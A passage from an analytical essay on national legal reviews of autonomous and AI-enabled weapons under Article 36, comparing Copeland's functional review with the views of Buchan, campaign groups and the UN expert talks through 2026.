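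They also distinguish learning that improves how a weapon pursues a fixed goal from learning that changes its behaviour more extensively. They think a weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle doesn't strictly need another review, provided the change doesn't increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. But a weapon that learns to engage targets closer to civilians than the original review considered would need one, even if the change made it better at destroying targets.

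This distinction is sensible, but somebody has to detect which kind of learning has occurred. Improving a weapon's aim could also change where its missed shots land. Each weapon may also learn from its own experience, so an army that sends out 100 identical drones could soon have 100 different ones to examine during a war. Researchers have suggested that systems could report their own changes and alert users when a review might be necessary. That would help, though the reviewer would have to test the reporting function too.

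Under McFarland and Assaad's condition, frequent reviews cannot make a learning weapon lawful if nobody can predict what it will do between them. The ICRC's warning that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature applies most strongly here. A state can avoid much of the problem by having its drones record data in service without learning from it. Engineers can then retrain the software at a base, test one new version and install it on every drone. The drones would adapt more slowly, but each change would be an ordinary retraining update, which the state can review before use.

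### Does the law require continuous review?

Buchan argues that Article 36 does not require states to review AI-enabled weapons continuously throughout their lives. It applies to a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, and in his view an existing one becomes new only when it undergoes a material change. He says some states and scholars have suggested that continuous review is required, and cites Australia's official guide and the article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders as examples.

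Copeland disagrees with Buchan more in some texts than in others. In 2020, Sanders and Copeland wrote that a state's review "must be" as iterative as the technology for the state to meet its obligations properly, which sounds like a claim about the law. In his thesis, Copeland proposes that states "should" extend their reviews across the life of a weapon. In his 2024 Lieber Institute post, he wrote that they "may" do so. The 2024 wording is compatible with Buchan's position, since a state may always do more than Article 36 requires.

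Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using "review" to mean both formally deciding whether a weapon is lawful and monitoring it to find out whether a new decision is necessary. Buchan's argument is persuasive about formal decisions. If a drone's software, performance and kind of mission have not changed since last year, Article 36 gives no obvious reason to decide its legality again. But a learning system's software may change materially without anyone ordering it, so a state cannot apply Buchan's test to such a system without monitoring it. Copeland's governance stage supplies the information needed for that test.

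They could still differ on the law in two situations, the first of which is a small change. Buchan cites the *Tallinn Manual* and statements by the ICRC and the British Ministry of Defence to support the requirement of material change, but the two statements are broader than his conclusion. The ICRC includes a weapon that has passed a review and was "subsequently modified", and the ministry promises further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. A lawyer who took these words literally would review more updates than Buchan would, though probably not purely cosmetic ones.

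The other situation is an unchanged weapon in a new environment. On a narrow reading of "new", sending the desert drone into a city does not trigger Article 36, because the drone is the same. Buchan could reply that the army has adopted a new method of warfare, but "method" covers general ways of using a weapon, such as attacking with swarms of drones, and may not include every change of terrain. Buchan also holds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon has not. Since he accepts that a change outside the weapon can require a new review, he has less reason to exclude a change of environment that makes the weapon's attacks unlawful.

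Copeland has the better argument. The original decision concerned the drone's normal or expected use, and the state has now decided on a different use that nobody has assessed. Even if Article 36 did not require a new review, a commander who relied on the drone without evidence of how it performs in a city would struggle to meet the duty to verify targets.

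## Who has adopted or disputed the approach?

Australia has come closest to adopting the functional review. Copeland, then the Australian Defence Force's director of operations and international law, reported in Articles of War in March 2024 that the force had revised its internal guide to reviewing new weapons. Part I covers definitions and responsibilities, Part II sets out the traditional steps for legal officers, and Part III adds further analysis for new technology, including autonomous weapons, based on the functional review. The force planned to trial Part III over the next 12 to 24 months.

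Older instructions from the Australian Department of Defence require a legal review before any "new or materially modified" weapon enters service. Staff must also involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point when they study, develop or acquire a weapon. These instructions are consistent with Copeland's proposal to start reviews early and repeat them after changes, but a reviewer could follow them without testing whether a drone recognises a surrendering crew.

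Copeland's post does not explain how the force would judge the trial. It would be useful to know how long the extra step takes and, above all, whether two teams with the same test data would set the same limits.

Copeland told Australian Defence Magazine about Lawful by Design, an Australian initiative to consider humanitarian law before engineers settle a system's main design decisions. According to the magazine, companies will have to show in their tenders how they have identified and reduced legal risks. This would give them a commercial reason to take the informative stage seriously, because a company that ignored the law could lose the contract. The Australian Department of Defence's 2026 policy on military AI has drawn criticism for giving less detail on testing than American and British frameworks do. That gap would matter to anyone carrying out a functional review, which depends on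 test results.

### The expert meetings

Australia has brought officials and specialists together three times to discuss the legal review of autonomous weapons. The first meeting was in Sydney in March 2023. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, describes the preparation for it, which included a study of every written submission that states had made to the UN talks on autonomous weapons over ten years. Sanders and Cavdarski found that states' positions on legal reviews had barely developed in that time. The study produced 18 points for discussion, which the participants expanded into 30 "elements of possible good practice".

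The participants identified several of the same problems as Copeland. They noted that assessing an autonomous function might require a broader analysis than reviewers normally carry out. They also asked which modifications require another review, and where a review ends and a legal adviser's work in the field begins. This agreement partly supports Copeland's diagnosis, but a state could accept that diagnosis in full and still prefer another remedy, such as a more demanding test of whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

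Copeland chaired the second meeting, in Sydney in April 2024. Government experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The introduction to the meeting's report, in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024), lists eight themes of the discussion. These include the need for several kinds of expertise, the role of industry and the sharing of information, but not the functional step. The introduction describes the participants as a community of "like-minded" states and practitioners, which is fair, since Russia, China, Israel and Turkey did not take part.

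For the third meeting, in March 2025, the Australian government moved the venue to Geneva and worked with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. The summary of the meeting's report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), describes a first day of presentations on national practice, along with discussion of how the ICRC, civil society and academics were helping. The stated aim was to improve practice through voluntary sharing, and a government that presents its procedure at such a meeting does not thereby endorse anyone else's.

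A firmer statement may come from *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, which Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja described as forthcoming in August 2025. They wrote it with Copeland, Sanders, Natalia Jevglevskaja and Renato Wolf. It would not bind any state, but it would give governments that have never reviewed an autonomous weapon a set of practices to copy.

### Support from other scholars

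Sanders and Cavdarski cite Copeland's approach as an example of the new methods that autonomy requires, but do not examine it further. In their post for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja apply the idea to military AI in general.

Goussac and Liivoja think that the first step of a traditional review can end the process too soon. For example, an air force might use software that studies surveillance images and lists buildings to bomb. An official might decide that the software is not a weapon, means or method of warfare because it carries no explosive and fires nothing, and end the review there. Goussac and Liivoja think that such a "narrow or legalistic" reading wastes a useful safeguard. They would have the state ask what the software does, whether international law regulates that function in any way, and whether the software can comply. The air force would then review the software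 because the rule of distinction governs the choice of targets.

Goussac and Liivoja's proposal goes well beyond Copeland's functional step, which covers only targeting law. They mention human rights law, environmental law, the law of the sea and space law as other rules that might apply to military AI. The extension closes a gap, since an error in a target list could kill as many people as an error in a drone. But it gives reviewers many more systems to examine, and most states have few reviewers. Its legal basis is also less certain, because for software outside Article 36 a state might have to rely on its general duty to implement humanitarian law, or on its own policy. Goussac and Liivoja accept any of these grounds and consider the wording of Article 36 a useful guide in each case.

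Most of this support comes from people who have worked with Copeland. Sanders wrote the 2020 and 2021 posts with him, Liivoja and Sanders wrote the 2022 article with him, and Goussac co-wrote the *Good Practices*. Buchan, who is more independent, cites Copeland on attaching conditions to a weapon's approval but denies that the law requires continuous review.

Copeland also has a professional stake in weapons reviews. He has carried them out for the Department of Defence for more than 15 years, and his directorate convened the 2024 meeting that he chaired. The podcast Law and the Future of War introduced him as a director of International Weapons Review, a legal practice that specialises in reviewing new weapons. He also teaches *Article 36 basic*, an online course on the subject from the HADR Institute. When his book came out in November 2024, the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security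 held a launch webinar, and Australia's ambassador for arms control took part. The institute also helped to organise the Geneva meeting a few months later.

The Australian trial, the meetings and the favorable citations all come from one small group of people, so they are not separate confirmations of the method. These connections don't count against the argument, and someone who had never reviewed a weapon would have been less likely to notice the problem. It would be much better evidence if a government outside that group adopted the functional step or published a review that used it.

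### The case for an international rule

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons object to relying on national reviews, whatever method the reviewers use. Article 36, a British group that shares its name with the treaty rule on weapons reviews, argued this in a briefing paper for UN delegates in April 2016. The paper predates Copeland's functional review, so it criticizes reliance on weapons reviews in general.

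One complaint is that few states carry out reviews. The group counted fewer than 30 with a known procedure. Buchan more recently counted fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. This does not necessarily mean that the number has fallen, because a state can have a procedure without being known to use it. Liivoja wrote in Articles of War in 2024 that he thought only "a handful" of states conducted reviews, though he also reported that Estonia and Finland had formalised their procedures and that France had issued instructions for its own. Sanders and Copeland themselves acknowledged in 2020 that limited state practice and the lack of standard methods made reviews less useful.

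The group also objects to the secrecy of reviews. A state does not have to publish a review or tell anyone that one is under way, and no international body checks the result. The people an army might use a drone against therefore have no say in whether it is lawful. The group found no evidence that national reviews had stopped states from adopting problematic weapons. This is weak evidence against reviews, since a government that rejected a weapon might leave no public record of it. The secrecy also prevents supporters from showing that reviews work.

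Some states consider human rights law or likely changes in the law in their reviews, while others do not. The group feared that narrow readings would let some governments approve weapons that others would refuse. A functional review could widen these differences because each state sets its own standard of compliance.

The group's deeper concern is human control over the use of force. A reviewer examines one weapon at a time and may find each acceptable, and every approval makes the next one easier. After ten years, an army could have handed most of its targeting to machines without anyone having decided that it should. The group argues that states must decide together how much control people have to keep, and that until they do, reviewers have no shared basis for judging whether a weapon leaves people enough control. A functional review can settle the level of control for a particular drone,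 but it cannot give a common answer to countries that read the law differently.

The two sides are closer on procedure. With Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, the group had studied how governments regulate medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. The early findings supported reviews in several phases, input from several disciplines, and a fresh review when new evidence of harm appears. Copeland later proposed much the same for autonomous weapons. The findings also supported independent enforcement and the publication of some results, but neither is among the eight elements of a functional review.

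Liivoja answers the campaigners by arguing that states don't have to choose between new rules and legal reviews. If states banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, a state that had accepted the ban would still have to determine, as part of its legal review, whether a given drone was unpredictable. A ban on anti-personnel mines is easier to apply, because the definition is short and the device is simple. Liivoja concludes that without effective national reviews, a new rule on autonomous weapons would have a negligible effect.

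This shows that a treaty would need reviews, but it leaves open whether reviews would be enough without a treaty, and Liivoja does not claim that they would be. The campaign group welcomes efforts to improve reviews and expects an international rule to make them more consistent, so the disagreement is largely about priorities. In 2016 the group wanted states to put their effort into a collective agreement, and warned that improving national reviews first would take a long time and divert resources. Sanders and Cavdarski reply in effect that improving reviews is worthwhile whatever the UN talks produce, because a state will have to check its weapons against either the existing law or a new one.

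The group has not softened its position. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until new international rules are in place. Under Goussac and Liivoja's approach, a state could use such software now if it passed a legal review.

### The UN talks

Governments disagree less about reviews than about new rules. According to Liivoja, the states that first promoted reviews in the UN expert group were also the firmest opponents of binding measures, which made advocates of a ban distrust the subject. That distrust has eased. In 2019 states endorsed a principle that largely repeats the wording of Article 36 and refers to new weapons in general. The expert group's 2023 report, adopted by consensus, deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Under the report, reviewers must seek to assess whether such weapons are "capable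 of being used" in conformity with the law, and should consider their technical performance, intended use, possible tasks and types of target.

A reviewer using the functional approach would need all of that information, but the 2023 test is easier to pass than Copeland's. Under the 2023 test, the imagined drone is capable of lawful use because it works well in open desert, regardless of how it performs in smoke. Copeland would have the reviewer also find out how it performs in smoke, which fits better with the words "some or all circumstances" in Article 36.

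*Rolling text* (2025), a later working draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), came closer to the functional approach. Under the draft, states should test systems in realistic simulations and review any modification with a significant impact on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Copeland's approach also focuses on how a change affects targeting. The draft contains no standard of compliance and no instruction to assess each function separately.

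The draft presented these measures as steps states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". The coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to delete the second phrase, pointing out that Article 36 already requires reviews. The coalition wanted the whole section to become the basis for binding rules.

The revised text still included legal reviews on 3 September 2026, when Armenia's delegate welcomed them, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair said the text now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Buchan's test for a new review also uses "material", but a reviewer must still decide whether retraining on one more type of tank counts as material.

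The group adopted its report the next day, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Those negotiations did not follow. The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026, and midway through it the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). However, the conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree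 to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributes the wording to Russia, which refused to accept "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the agreed wording is not in dispute.

The delay affects legal reviews most on the issue of human control. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia's delegate argued at a preparatory meeting in September that each state should decide on the specific forms of control for itself. Austria's delegate warned that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. For now, a state that carries out a functional review has to decide how much control existing law requires, much as Russia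 prefers. If governments agree on binding rules by 2028, a reviewer could apply them without changing Copeland's procedure, since its first element is to identify the rules that govern each function.
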